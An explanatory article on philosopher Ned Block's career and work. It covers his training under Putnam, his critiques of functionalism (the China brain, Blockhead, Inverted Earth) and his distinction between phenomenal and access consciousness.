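# Ned Block: His Career and Work in the Philosophy of Mind

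## How did Ned Block become a philosopher, and what posts and honors has he held?

Ned Block (born 1942) is an American philosopher of mind who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until 1996 and has taught at New York University (NYU) since. Philosophers and scientists read him mainly for his claims that a system could do everything a mind does and still have no experience, and that having an experience differs from being able to think about it, report it and act on it. The first claim contradicts the theory of mind that his teacher, Hilary Putnam, had proposed.

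### Chicago, MIT and Harvard

Block grew up in Chicago. His grandparents were immigrants, and his father, the first in the family born in the United States, spoke Yiddish as a child and lived above a Yiddish cafe. In a 2022 podcast interview, Phi Beta Kappa's *2021 Lebowitz Award Winners on How We Perceive Our Selves*, Block recalled that he was a first-generation college student and had "pretty much never heard of philosophy" before he left home. By his own account, he had read every science fiction book in the downtown branch of the Chicago public library. He went to MIT to become an electrical engineer.

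On his first day there he took a course from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher in the existentialist and phenomenological tradition, which starts by carefully describing experience as people live it. The course got him interested in philosophy. He gave up engineering for physics and, as he told Closer To Truth in *Five Questions with Ned Block* (2024), finished with a degree in physics and philosophy. MIT News, in *Philosopher Ned Block receives Muh Award*, describes the 1964 degree as physics and humanities.

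Putnam came to MIT in Block's second year, and Block took a course from him every semester. According to the Harvard Gazette's memorial tribute, *Hilary Whitehall Putnam, 89* (2023), MIT recruited Putnam from Princeton in 1961 to head its new philosophy department, and he moved to Harvard in 1965. That was the year after Block graduated, and at Harvard Putnam supervised Block's doctoral thesis. Block and MIT both date his PhD to 1971, though his profile on the academic directory PhilPeople, *Ned Block*, gives 1972.

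Block singles out a course with Philippa Foot, rather than those with Dreyfus or Putnam, as a defining moment. Foot was an Oxford philosopher visiting MIT, and he studied John Locke and Ludwig Wittgenstein with her in his last undergraduate year. She was a strong advocate of Wittgenstein, but listening to her, Block realized that he was on Locke's side. Locke, writing in the seventeenth century, thought experience consisted of ideas in each person's mind, and he wondered whether a violet might produce in one man the same idea that a marigold produces in another, without either ever finding out. Wittgenstein distrusted the notion of private inner items that only their owner could know.

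Block returned to this quarrel more than forty years later in his 2007 essay "Wittgenstein and Qualia". He uses "qualia" there to mean the contents of experience that ordinary language cannot fully capture. According to the Institut Jean Nicod's summary in *Prix et Conférences Jean Nicod*, Wittgenstein accepted a harmless version of the idea that two people's color experiences might be switched, but rejected a version that is more dangerous because it supplies an argument for qualia. Block replies that anyone who accepts the harmless version has no way to resist the dangerous one. He revised the essay for a volume in Putnam's honor.

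Putnam mainly influenced how Block worked. In a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block’s Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Ian Phillips reports that Block credits Putnam with showing him how useful science fiction examples can be in philosophy and teaching him to take science seriously. Block's boyhood visits to the Chicago library had presumably made him receptive to the first lesson. The second took hold in graduate school, where he attended many psychology courses.

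The two lessons can conflict. A story about an imaginary creature is easy to invent, and Phillips objects that a story one can easily enjoy may still describe something impossible; nobody takes the warp drives of *Star Trek* as evidence that such engines could exist. Phillips considers Block more careful on this point than many of the people who borrow his examples, and says Block treats the intuitions those examples provoke as fallible. Over the decades, Block's own work has steadily shifted from imaginary cases toward laboratory research.

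### The theory Putnam was developing

Putnam's theory was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is whichever state is typically caused by injury and in turn causes distress, a wish for it to stop, and wincing or pulling away. That pattern of causes and effects is the role of pain. In humans, some mechanism in the nervous system carries out the role, and philosophers call that mechanism the realizer. On this view, a creature with a quite different body or a suitably built machine would also be in pain if something inside it carried out the same role.

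For many purposes, one can describe a computing device completely by listing how it passes from one internal state to the next and what output it gives for each input, without specifying whether it is made of transistors or cogwheels. In "Minds and Machines", the 1960 paper that the Harvard Gazette credits with founding the position, Putnam treated human mental states in this way, as realizations of the internal states of a computational device. This approach appealed strongly to psychology. As Block later explained in an essay on the varieties of functionalism, a psychologist who thinks of the mind as running a program can break a mental process down into simpler and simpler ones, until the only steps left are as mechanical as the basic operations of a digital computer. Because these steps need no intelligence, the explanation does not assume what it was meant to explain.

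Functionalism dominated the philosophy of mind and cognitive science for decades and still has many defenders. Putnam, who had a reputation for changing his mind, published a book against the theory 28 years after proposing it. Block's best-known attack on it, "Troubles with Functionalism", had appeared ten years earlier, in 1978.

### Twenty-five years at MIT

After Harvard, Block returned to MIT for a one-year postdoctoral fellowship in psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language, and he stayed involved with psychology from then on. Block says the fellowship ran through 1971–72 and his assistant professorship began the next year, but MIT News lists him as an assistant professor from 1971. The most likely explanation is that MIT counted the fellowship year as part of his service, since it also credits him with 25 years of teaching. He became an associate professor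 in 1977 and was a full professor from 1983 to 1996.

He also chaired the philosophy section of MIT's Department of Linguistics and Philosophy from 1989 to 1995, according to MIT, though an author note on the book site 49th Shelf, *Ned Block*, gives 1990 as the start. Philip Khoury, then dean of the humanities school, said that Block had helped build the doctoral program in philosophy into a national leader. He said this when the school gave Block its Robert A. Muh Alumni Award in 2005, so the praise is probably somewhat generous. Alex Byrne, a colleague and friend, remembered lively classes with plenty of argument, slides and examples from science fiction.

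One of those examples was Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who behaves much as people do but has nothing like a human brain. Block asked how anyone could find out whether such a creature is conscious, and what accepting him as one of us would show about our concept of consciousness. The example is typical of how Block uses fiction, in that it changes one thing, physical makeup, and keeps everything else as close to the human case as possible.

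Most of the writing he is known for dates from these years. In 1972 he and the philosopher Jerry Fodor published "What Psychological States Are Not". "Psychologism and Behaviorism", which describes the imagined machine that others named Blockhead, appeared in 1981. "On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness", his major statement of the difference between experience and access, followed in 1995. He also edited a volume on mental imagery and a two-volume collection, *Readings in Philosophy of Psychology*, and wrote a paper on why mirrors reverse left and right but not up and down.

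Some of Block's work at MIT was outside the philosophy of mind. With the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, he published "IQ, Heritability and Inequality" in 1974, a two-part paper of nearly 140 pages, and in 1995 he wrote "How Heritability Misleads about Race" alone. Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that goes with genetic differences among its members. Block's main argument in 1995 was that heritability does not measure how far genes determine a trait. Genes give people five fingers on each hand, but the heritability of finger number is low because most departures from five come from accidents and other outside causes. Conversely, when only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it went along with a difference in chromosomes, though nobody would say that genes determine who wears earrings. A high heritability for IQ within one racial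 group therefore cannot establish that genes explain a difference in average scores between two groups. That difference could still come entirely from how the groups live and how others treat them.

As a sophomore in 1962, Block headed the MIT Civil Rights Committee, a student group that sponsored talks by Malcolm X and James Baldwin. Malcolm X's talk caused considerable controversy on campus. Block has since posted copies of his correspondence with Malcolm X on his website for their historical interest, though they are barely legible.

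### New York University and its center

Block moved to NYU in 1996, with appointments in philosophy and psychology and at the Center for Neural Science. Since 2005 he has been a Silver Professor, one of the university's named chairs. In the 2022 interview he dated his interest in neuroscience to about twenty years before, when the field was producing results that he thought were "crying out for somebody to try to figure out what they meant". He has since written papers with neuroscientists, and in his book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) he uses such research to distinguish perception from thought. He was still publishing in 2026, including papers on whether a machine could be conscious.

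Block and the philosopher David Chalmers direct the NYU Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness, which works on foundational questions in the sciences of mind and brain. It hosts postdoctoral fellows, runs research workshops and stages public debates. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin, gave its inaugural lecture on October 24, 2012. His announced topic was consciousness as integrated information. Tononi's theory, in brief, identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts form a single whole that carries more information than the parts do separately.

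The two directors disagree about whether consciousness is physical. Chalmers, a dualist, argues that physical facts cannot account for experience, while Block, a physicalist, holds that everything is physical, including experience. Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind* (1996) argued at length against materialism and, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences summarizes it in *David John Chalmers*, for consciousness as a fundamental property of nature.

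In "Max Black's Objection to Mind-Body Identity" (2006), Block, a physicalist, examines and rejects an old objection to the view that an experience is a brain state. Suppose someone claims that a certain feeling of pain is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity. To make the claim, she has to think of the pain in some way, and the natural way is by how it feels. How it feels then seems to be an extra property, which the identity was supposed to account for but doesn't. Block suspects that the same thought lies behind the philosopher Frank Jackson's well-known argument that a person could know all the physical facts about color and still learn something on first seeing red.

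The center's debates have covered both perception and artificial intelligence. On April 17, 2017, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness held "Is There Unconscious Perception?" The five speakers were Block, Phillips, and the psychologists Marisa Carrasco, Hakwan Lau and Megan Peters. That October, Yann LeCun, an NYU professor and then head of AI research at Facebook, debated the psychologist Gary Marcus on whether artificial intelligence needs more innate machinery, meaning structure that a learning system has from the start. A debate in March 2023 was about whether language models need sensory grounding, or contact with the world through senses, to mean or understand anything. A two-day conference on the philosophy of deep learning followed.

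From June 22 to 25, 2023, the center ran the 26th annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, the main society in the field, which Block had earlier led. Thomas Nagel, the philosopher who wrote "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", gave a keynote on the relation between mind and matter, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux gave another. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke about why conscious states seem too rich to put into words. Symposia covered consciousness in animals other than mammals and the mathematics of describing experience. The center has continued to cover a mix of subjects, with a conference on consciousness in infants in early 2025.

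### Honors

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Block a member in 2004, according to its entry *Ned Block*. He has been president of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology, which brings philosophers together with psychologists, and of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, where neuroscientists make up much of the membership. This suggests that his readers come from all three fields. The *Philosophers' Annual* selects ten outstanding papers from each year's philosophy. According to Closer To Truth's *Ned Block*, it has chosen his work for 1983, 1990, 1995, 2002 and 2010, a span few philosophers match.

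He gave the William James Lectures at Harvard in 2012 and the John Locke Lectures at Oxford in 2013. His Jean Nicod Prize, a French award for philosophers who work on the mind, is sometimes dated 2013 and sometimes 2014 because the Institut Jean Nicod awarded him the 2013 prize but held the ceremony and his four lectures at the École normale supérieure in Paris in May 2014. In the first lecture, he asked how researchers could separate the brain's basis for consciousness from its basis for reports of consciousness, a problem that had by then become central to his work.

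Adam Pautz and Daniel Stoljar also honored Block with *Blockheads!*, a volume they edited for MIT Press in 2019. It contains eighteen papers by colleagues, friends and former students (including both editors), and Block replies to each contributor. According to the abstract of *In Praise of Poise*, a chapter in the book, the title jokingly refers both to Block's imaginary counterexample to the Turing test (Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its conversation) and to the contributors, as enthusiasts for Block.

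The replies are fairly typical of how Block argues. He challenges one philosopher's account of color by citing how honey bees sort colors, and another's account of illusions by noting that four-day-old chicks are subject to them. He answers those who doubt that people could be badly wrong about their own experience by citing patients who are paralyzed on one side and deny it. His shortest reply simply thanks Carrasco, whose experiments on attention have shaped much of his recent work.

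Phillips finds the exchange with Putnam the most moving. In his paper for the volume, Putnam wrote that two of Block's essays from 2007, one of them "Wittgenstein and Qualia", had influenced his thinking about perception as W. V. Quine's famous papers had once influenced his thinking about mathematics. Block wrote his reply shortly after Putnam's death, fifty-five years after they first met.

Block shared the 2021 Lebowitz Prize with Phillips, who reviewed the book. Phi Beta Kappa and the American Philosophical Association always give the prize to two philosophers who hold contrasting views on a question of current interest, and the winners present their disagreement in public. Block and Phillips did so in Chicago in February 2022, on perception, consciousness and the self. Phillips had read Block's papers as an undergraduate and said they helped show him how philosophy could engage with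 science. He recalled that Block's response was "great" when he first presented criticism of Block's views. The criticism had some effect, since Block said in the interview that he still believed in wholly unconscious perception but now thought the evidence for it was weaker than he once believed.

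## Why did Block reject the theory his teacher had proposed?

Block objected to functionalism mainly because he thought it left out experience. He published this argument in 1978 and spent much of the next twelve years defending and extending it.

### A mind as a table

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, starts with a simple version of the theory that he and Fodor had described in 1972. On this version, a table can describe a mind. For every internal state and every input, the table gives an output and a next state. Block's illustration is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents):

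| | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A nickel goes in** | No output; go to state 2 | Coke; go to state 1 |
| **A dime goes in** | Coke; stay in state 1 | Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

State 2 is in effect the machine's record that it already has five cents. Any device that moves between two conditions in this pattern has both states, whatever form the record takes. State 1 could be called the desire for a dime and state 2 the desire for a nickel, though no functionalist would seriously say that a Coke machine has desires. Functionalists did claim that a vastly larger table describes a person, and that pain, for example, is one of the states in it.

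Functionalists had arrived at this view by criticizing two others. Behaviorists defined mental states as dispositions to behave, but functionalists objected that two systems could behave alike while only one had the inner states that make a mind. Block uses the term liberalism for this mistake of attributing minds to things that have none. Other philosophers identified pain with a type of brain state, but functionalists objected that a creature without a brain might still feel pain. Denying minds to things that have them is what Block calls chauvinism. He set out to show that functionalists must also make at least one of these mistakes.

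### The little men and the people of China

Imagine a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head. Inside the head, nerves from the sense organs switch on lights, and buttons activate the nerves that move the muscles. A crowd of little men works there, and a card on the wall shows a letter for the current state. Each man handles one square of your table. For example, one man waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. He needs to understand nothing else. If all the men do their jobs, the body goes through the states in your table and acts as you would.

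Block then gives a version that is more likely to be compatible with the laws of nature. The government of China converts to functionalism and has its billion citizens do the little men's jobs for an hour. Each citizen has a two-way radio linked to other citizens and to the artificial body, and satellites visible from all over the country display the system's current state. An hour is long enough because a system's organization depends on what it would do given any input, including inputs it never receives.

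When the body stubs its toe, most readers feel that the only people there are the billion with radios, and that none of them is in pain from it. Block's own claim is more cautious than many retellings of it. He says there is "prima facie doubt", or doubt at first sight, whether the system has any mental states, especially experiences. Even this doubt is a problem for the theory, because if pain just is a certain state in the table, then anything in that state is in pain, and there should be nothing left to doubt. Block named this the Absent Qualia Argument, and he credits Putnam with the basic idea for the example.

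Block admits that intuitions about minds are especially suspect, since a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" seems no likelier to have experiences than a crowd of little men. But we can overrule the doubt in our own case because we know that we have both brains and experiences, and we have no such knowledge about the little men. Nor can we infer from the body's winces that the system feels pain, because we can better explain them by the fact that somebody designed the system to copy ours.

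The argument is therefore about the burden of proof. Block's rule is to reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if there is no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine. He thought that functionalists had offered their view as a hypothesis and gradually came to treat it as established. Block's example alone would not refute a functionalist who had a strong argument for the theory, because she could reasonably accept that the China system feels pain.

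### Replies

Putnam had anticipated the problem when he proposed that pain is a functional state. He added that no creature capable of pain can consist of parts that each have the kind of organization needed for pain, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature that feels pain. Block objects that this condition is ad hoc and hard to state properly. If it excludes only systems whose parts all have minds, it does not exclude the hollow-headed body, because its limbs and sense organs have no minds. If it excludes any system with a part that has a mind, it would imply that pregnant women cannot feel pain.

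A better version would exclude systems whose organization depends crucially on parts that have minds. Block objects with a story about people much smaller than electrons, who fly tiny spaceships so that the ships behave exactly like the particles of ordinary matter. You settle in their part of the universe, eat and breathe what they have made, and after a few years consist mainly of spaceships. Your brain chemistry works as before, and Block thinks you would still feel pain, even though your organization now depends on trillions of pilots.

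The story also helps explain the original intuition. The spaceships have crews, so the presence of minds inside the system can't be what bothers us. Block suggests that we are responding to a difference in psychology and neurophysiology, because little men with cards and buttons have replaced the processes in a human head. He concedes that the intuition weakens in an intermediate case, where each of a billion little men imitates one of your neurons. Popular accounts of the China example often describe this neuron-by-neuron version, which gives his argument less support.

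Other critics, William Lycan and David Rosenthal, attacked the intuition directly, arguing that it comes from looking too closely. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, they said, the particles bouncing around you would not look like an experience either. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block accepts that this changes one's intuitions, and answers with a variant in which a single little man does the whole job, with no crowd to distract anyone. He also concludes that such intuitions are easy to manipulate and that one should always ask where they come from.

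Paul and Patricia Churchland calculated that a human table would need more operators than a one followed by thirty million zeros. They objected that we can't imagine a crowd that large, so our intuitions about a billion people can't be applied to it. Sayan replies in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that they wrongly assigned an operator to every possible combination of input and state. Block can also reply that he needs the system to be possible only in the widest sense, whether or not the laws of nature permit it.

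Sydney Shoemaker, a functionalist, argued that absent qualia are impossible. If a state without any feeling could do everything that pain does, it would also cause the belief that one is in pain, and the feeling would seem to make no difference to what anyone believes. Nobody could then know about his own feelings by introspection, which Shoemaker considered absurd. Block replied in "Are Absent Qualia Impossible?" (1980) that this does not follow. The feeling may well cause the belief in us, even if something else could cause it in another system. Shoemaker wrote a rejoinder, and the two never settled the matter. One difficulty with Block's answer is that the little men's system would be sincerely and completely wrong about itself, if it has beliefs at all.

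Some philosophers accept that the system would be conscious. Pautz and Stoljar's introduction to *Blockheads!* names Arnold Zuboff and Chalmers as opponents of Block on this case. In a 1995 argument, Chalmers imagines a series of systems between you and the functional duplicate, each with a few more of your neurons replaced. If the duplicate weren't conscious, your experiences would have to fade or vanish somewhere along the series while you went on insisting that nothing had changed. He finds that much harder to believe than that the duplicate is conscious.

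Block has become less sure. According to Pautz and Stoljar, he says in one of his 2019 replies that we have no idea how to find out that such systems lack experience. In another reply in the same book, he says flatly that the China system has none because it lacks the necessary biology. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the first is about what anyone could establish and the second is only what his preferred theory implies.

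### Too generous or too strict

Some functionalists took their definitions of mental states from common sense. In Block's toy example of such a definition, pain is the state that skin damage causes and that in turn causes a cry of "ouch" and a second state, worry, which wrinkles the brow. It would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that satisfies this definition and feels nothing. Common sense could supply a much longer definition, but the little men could satisfy that too, so tightening the definition in this way would not avoid the problem Block calls liberalism.

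Other functionalists, including Putnam, left it to scientific psychology to define mental states. On this view, a system has the same mental states as humans only if it shares the inner processes that psychologists discover in humans. Block objects by imagining that we trade with Martians, watch each other's films and read their philosophy journals, then discover that their minds work very differently inside. Perhaps they store a great deal and compute little, while we do the reverse. Block argues that it would be chauvinism to conclude from this difference that the Martians never enjoyed our films.

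The stricter definition may not account for experience anyway. Little men could also carry out the basic operations of a scientific psychology, with one fetching items from a list, for example, and another comparing them. Block is willing to grant that this system remembers and believes things, since any true psychological theory of us would be true of it, but he still doubts that it feels anything.

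The same dilemma arises when functionalists say what counts as an input or an output. Defining outputs as movements of arms and legs denies minds to snakes, and defining them as nerve impulses denies minds to anything without nerves. Functionalists could identify inputs and outputs only by number, but then the economy of Bolivia would qualify as having a mind if a rich enough sheik arranged its credits, debits and growth rates to match his own mental states. Block takes it as given that the economy of Bolivia cannot have a mind.

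He doubts that any physical description falls between these extremes. A badly burned person might communicate in Morse code through her brain waves, thinking exciting thoughts for dots and dull ones for dashes. Her brain would then be part of her output device. Functionalists hold that no single physical description covers the inner states of all possible minds, so they should expect none to cover the inputs and outputs either.

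Block did not call his argument a conclusive refutation. He allowed that a "universal psychology" covering humans, Martians and everyone else would solve the problem of the Martians, but said nobody could yet tell whether such a science was possible. To explain experience, he tentatively proposed looking at the physical makeup of whatever processes the information. He has developed this suggestion ever since.

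### A machine that looks up its answers

A common defense of functionalism was that a friend who turned out to be full of little men would still think, because what goes on inside matters only if it affects behavior. Block attacked this defense in 1981 by describing a machine that converses perfectly but has no intelligence.

Block first gave his opponents the best definition of intelligence he could find. The Turing test relies on a human judge, so its result depends on how gullible the judge is. Joseph Weizenbaum's simple program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, had fooled people in short exchanges. Block therefore dropped the judge and defined intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, rather than being clever.

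Suppose a large team writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation between two parties in which one party's contributions all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would. They record all the conversations on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, picks one and types its fourth, and so on.

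The machine can answer anything, so it is intelligent by the definition, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, someone on the team thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man can play brilliantly while knowing almost nothing about chess.

Block rejects the objection that any computer's intelligence belongs to its programmers. Programmers could give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he argues, and what it then did with them would be its own achievement. His machine, however, only searches a list, and it would be just as stupid if the tapes had come into existence by accident. So whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, a thesis he called psychologism. He avoids returning to chauvinism because he excludes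 only one very simple kind of processing and leaves open how many other kinds could support thought.

Frank Jackson later named the machine Blockhead. The basic idea is older than Block's paper. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces it to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who remarked in 1956 that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would meet Turing's definition without thinking in the usual sense. Block worked out the argument in detail and answered the objections to it.

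Blockhead is a problem more for behaviorists than for functionalists, who consider what happens between input and output. It also concerns intelligence rather than experience. Pautz and Stoljar report that Block favors a computational account of intelligence, on which the China system is intelligent and Blockhead is not.

### How big would the machine be?

Suppose the judge speaks 20 times and has only 1,000 possible remarks each time. That gives 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different sequences, and the machine needs a final reply for each. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so storing one reply per atom would take ten billion Earths. Block made a less restricted estimate for an hour of conversation, assuming 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

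Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, based an objection on these sizes. He calculated that the observable universe could hold fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits of information, even if each bit took up only the smallest volume that physics allows. English carries about five bits per word, and each further bit doubles the number of conversations to store, so storing them all would fill the universe once they reached about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk.

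The estimate hardly depends on the details, because doubling the storage adds only about 0.06 seconds. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit to about 27 seconds by requiring that stored replies, traveling at the speed of light, arrive in time to be used. A store one mile in radius with a trillion bits in every cubic centimeter would reach its limit in less than six seconds.

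A lucky or well-prepared machine might still have memorized just the conversations that a judge happens to try. Shieber deals with this by sampling conversations at random. If a machine does well in at least 75 of 100, the chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations is about 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations and the same success rate, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that passes enough tests of a minute or more is therefore almost certainly doing something other than looking up answers.

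Block had answered the objection about the machine's size in 1981, long before Shieber's calculations. His opponents were defining what intelligence is, and a definition fails if even one counterexample is possible, whether or not anyone could ever build it. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber rejects this last point because, under current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides. But he grants that the machine is conceptually possible and that Block is right in principle.

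Block and Shieber can therefore both be right. Intelligence does not consist in passing the test, as Block shows, and Shieber shows that in our universe a pass would still be excellent evidence against mere memorization. Even Shieber's improved criterion sets a condition on a machine's internal workings, as Block's thesis requires, because it rules out machines that need exponentially growing storage.

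### Inverted Earth

Block and Fodor had already used Locke's idea of switched color experiences against functionalism. In *Inverted Earth* (1990), Block offers an example he considers better. On Inverted Earth the sky is yellow, grass is red, and people call the yellow sky "blue". Scientists drug you, put color-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you there. The lenses cancel the switch, so the sky looks as it always did. Block argues that after enough years among the locals, your thoughts and perceptions of the sky come to represent yellow, as theirs do, while your experience stays the same. The example also challenges philosophers who hold that what an experience is like depends on what it represents in the outside world. However, Pautz and Stoljar point out that Block assumes experience stays the same if the brain's response does, which those philosophers would deny.

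### Why Putnam changed his mind

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam gave his own reasons for abandoning functionalism, mostly about belief and meaning. He had argued in the 1970s that "meanings" are not in the head. In his thought experiment, the liquid in the lakes of a distant planet looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Your double there has the same internal organization as you, but his word "water" refers to something else, so his beliefs differ from yours. A table of internal states therefore cannot determine what a person believes. Block had mentioned this difficulty in 1978 and set it aside by limiting the discussion to states that depend only on what is inside the person.

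Putnam also came to think that his old argument against brain-state theories applied to functionalism. He now said that creatures running different programs can share a belief, just as creatures with different bodies can, and that they need not share a computational state. This is close to what Block had said about the Martians. Putnam also argued that, if one ignores inputs and outputs, any ordinary physical object can count as going through the states of any such table, which would make having the right organization trivial.

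Block kept a form of functionalism for belief. According to Pautz and Stoljar, he holds that what a belief represents depends on both its role inside the system and its causal connections to things outside, which allows for Putnam's point about water. On that account, a system made up of the people of China could believe that it was in pain, whether or not it felt any.

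## What did Block find out about consciousness and perception?

Block imagined that the people of China might together process information as a mind does and still feel nothing. In the 1990s he argued that experience and the use of information can also occur separately in human beings, at least in principle, and that scientists who overlook this distinction misinterpret good data. He had taught the distinction for years before he published his main statement of it, *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995). He later looked for experiments that would show one actually occurring without the other.

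### Two meanings of one word

Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, or what it is like to see, hear or feel something. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity, and says that people can only point to it with synonyms and examples. He defines access consciousness by what a state does. A state is access-conscious if its content is "poised" for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block treats speech as the least important of these uses because he wants to allow that chimpanzees, which do not speak, have access-conscious states.

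When you look at a red cup, you normally have both phenomenal and access consciousness of it. The cup looks a certain way to you, and you can also describe it, reach for it or conclude that someone has made coffee. Because the two nearly always occur together, we use one word for both. Block calls consciousness a mongrel concept and compares it with the "degree of heat" that experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence tried to measure. Their test of whether a source could melt paraffin measured temperature, while their test of how much ice it melted in a given time measured heat, so one source could come out both hotter and colder than another.

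Block told the interviewer Neil Manson that a mongrel concept has no scientific unity and leads people to confuse the things it covers. "Consciousness" is a mongrel concept, but "dirt" is not, although there are many kinds of dirt. People use "consciousness" to mean experience and access, but also self-consciousness, the ability to think about oneself, which a dog may lack even though it feels pain.

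### The mistake about blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, leaves people with blind areas in their field of view. Some of these patients have blindsight. When an experimenter flashes a line in the blind area and asks what they saw, they say "nothing", but they reliably guess correctly when asked whether the line was vertical or horizontal.

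They do not use this information unless someone prompts them. The psychologist Tony Marcel remarked that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Block thinks Marcel was taking some poetic license, since these patients probably can't make out a glass there. Marcel and several philosophers inferred that consciousness has the function of making information available for reasoning and action, since patients who are not conscious of what is in the blind area also do not use information about it unprompted.

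Block objects that the patient lacks both kinds of consciousness, experience and access. The missing access is enough to explain why he doesn't reach for the glass, because having access to the information means being able to use it to guide actions like reaching. His failure to reach therefore doesn't show what experience does. The lack of experience may cause the lack of access, but Block calls that a "bold hypothesis", which needs evidence of its own. The lack of access could also cause the lack of experience, or something else could cause both.

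Block found a similar slip in the work of the philosopher John Searle. Searle accepted a neurosurgeon's report that some epileptics can walk or drive home during a seizure while "totally unconscious", though only in a routine way, and he concluded that consciousness makes behavior flexible and creative. Elsewhere he wrote that a driver who was totally unconscious of the road would crash. Block thinks Searle meant experience in the first case and access in the second. An epileptic who walks through a crowd without hitting anyone presumably sees the people he avoids, but his thinking is impaired.

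Even when researchers know exactly what a patient has lost, they can misjudge what it was for. Block borrows a story about Martians who want to learn the function of a drinking fountain in the Pentagon. When they vaporize it, the pipes spurt noisily and everyone comes out to look, so the Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices.

### One without the other

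Block's main example of access without experience is an imaginary "super-blindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X in his blind area pops into his head, the way the answer to a problem might. He can report the X and reason about it, but he says that he doesn't see it. Block chose this case over a robot that thinks but feels nothing because fewer people would dispute it. He knew of no real patient like this in 1995, and every lead he had followed "fizzled". He took this as a sign that experience and access may be closely connected after all.

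He later mentioned one possible real case to Manson. A man who had lost most of his primary visual cortex said he was blind, and could not tell whether the lights were on. But he could read words and recognize faces when they appeared in the part of his visual field served by the surviving cortex. He reported no visual sensations, and said only, "It clicks."

Block gives what he considers a real, everyday example of experience without access. You are deep in conversation when you realize, at noon, that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside your window for some time. Block says you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. He concedes that he is relying on introspection.

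Block's own definition of access consciousness weakens his drill example. The definition requires only that information be poised for use, and you could presumably have noticed the drill at any moment before noon. Phillips objects to such cases on this ground, distinguishing information available to a person from information the person is using. By 2022 Block agreed that everyday examples were not enough and that the case had to rest on experiments.

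### Why reports cannot settle it

*Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007) describes a difficulty for experiments on consciousness that Block calls the methodological puzzle. Researchers mostly learn about people's experiences from what people report, and people can report only what they have access to. If a certain kind of brain activity accompanies every reported experience, it could be the basis of the experience, the access, or both.

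A patient known as G.K. shows how hard this is in practice. Because of a brain injury, he can identify an object on his left only if nothing on his right competes with it. When he denies seeing a face on the left, the brain area that responds to faces is nearly as active as when he reports one. He may be experiencing a face without being able to tell anyone, or that activity may not be enough for experience, and asking him won't settle which. Block proposes looking for the theory that best explains all the evidence, without giving reports special authority.

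### Letters and rectangles

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed grids of letters, for example three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. People said they could see all or almost all of the letters, but they could name only about four. Sperling then played a tone just after the letters vanished to tell people which row to report: high for the top row, medium for the middle and low for the bottom. They could now name all or almost all of the letters in whichever row he picked. Since they couldn't know in advance which row that would be, they must have kept information about nearly the whole grid for a moment after it disappeared.

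Landman and colleagues extended the method in 2003. They showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again. A pointer picked out one rectangle, and the person had to say whether it had changed its orientation between the two displays. After correcting for guesses, the researchers estimated how many rectangles people could keep track of:

| When the pointer appeared | Rectangles tracked |
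|---|---|
| With the first display | Almost 8 |
| During the blank, up to 1.5 seconds after the first display | 6 to 7 |
| With the second display | 4 |

The middle row matters most to Block. The rectangles had disappeared, yet people could still use information about most of them, and they lost much of it once the second display came on. Sligte and colleagues later found the same pattern with up to 32 items and, after much practice, for up to four seconds.

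Four is also roughly the capacity of visual working memory, the store that keeps information ready for reasoning and report. Block supports this figure with different experiments, in which rhesus monkeys watched researchers drop apple slices into two buckets. The monkeys went to the fuller bucket when the buckets held three and four slices, but chose at random when they held three and eight, apparently because eight slices were too many to keep in mind.

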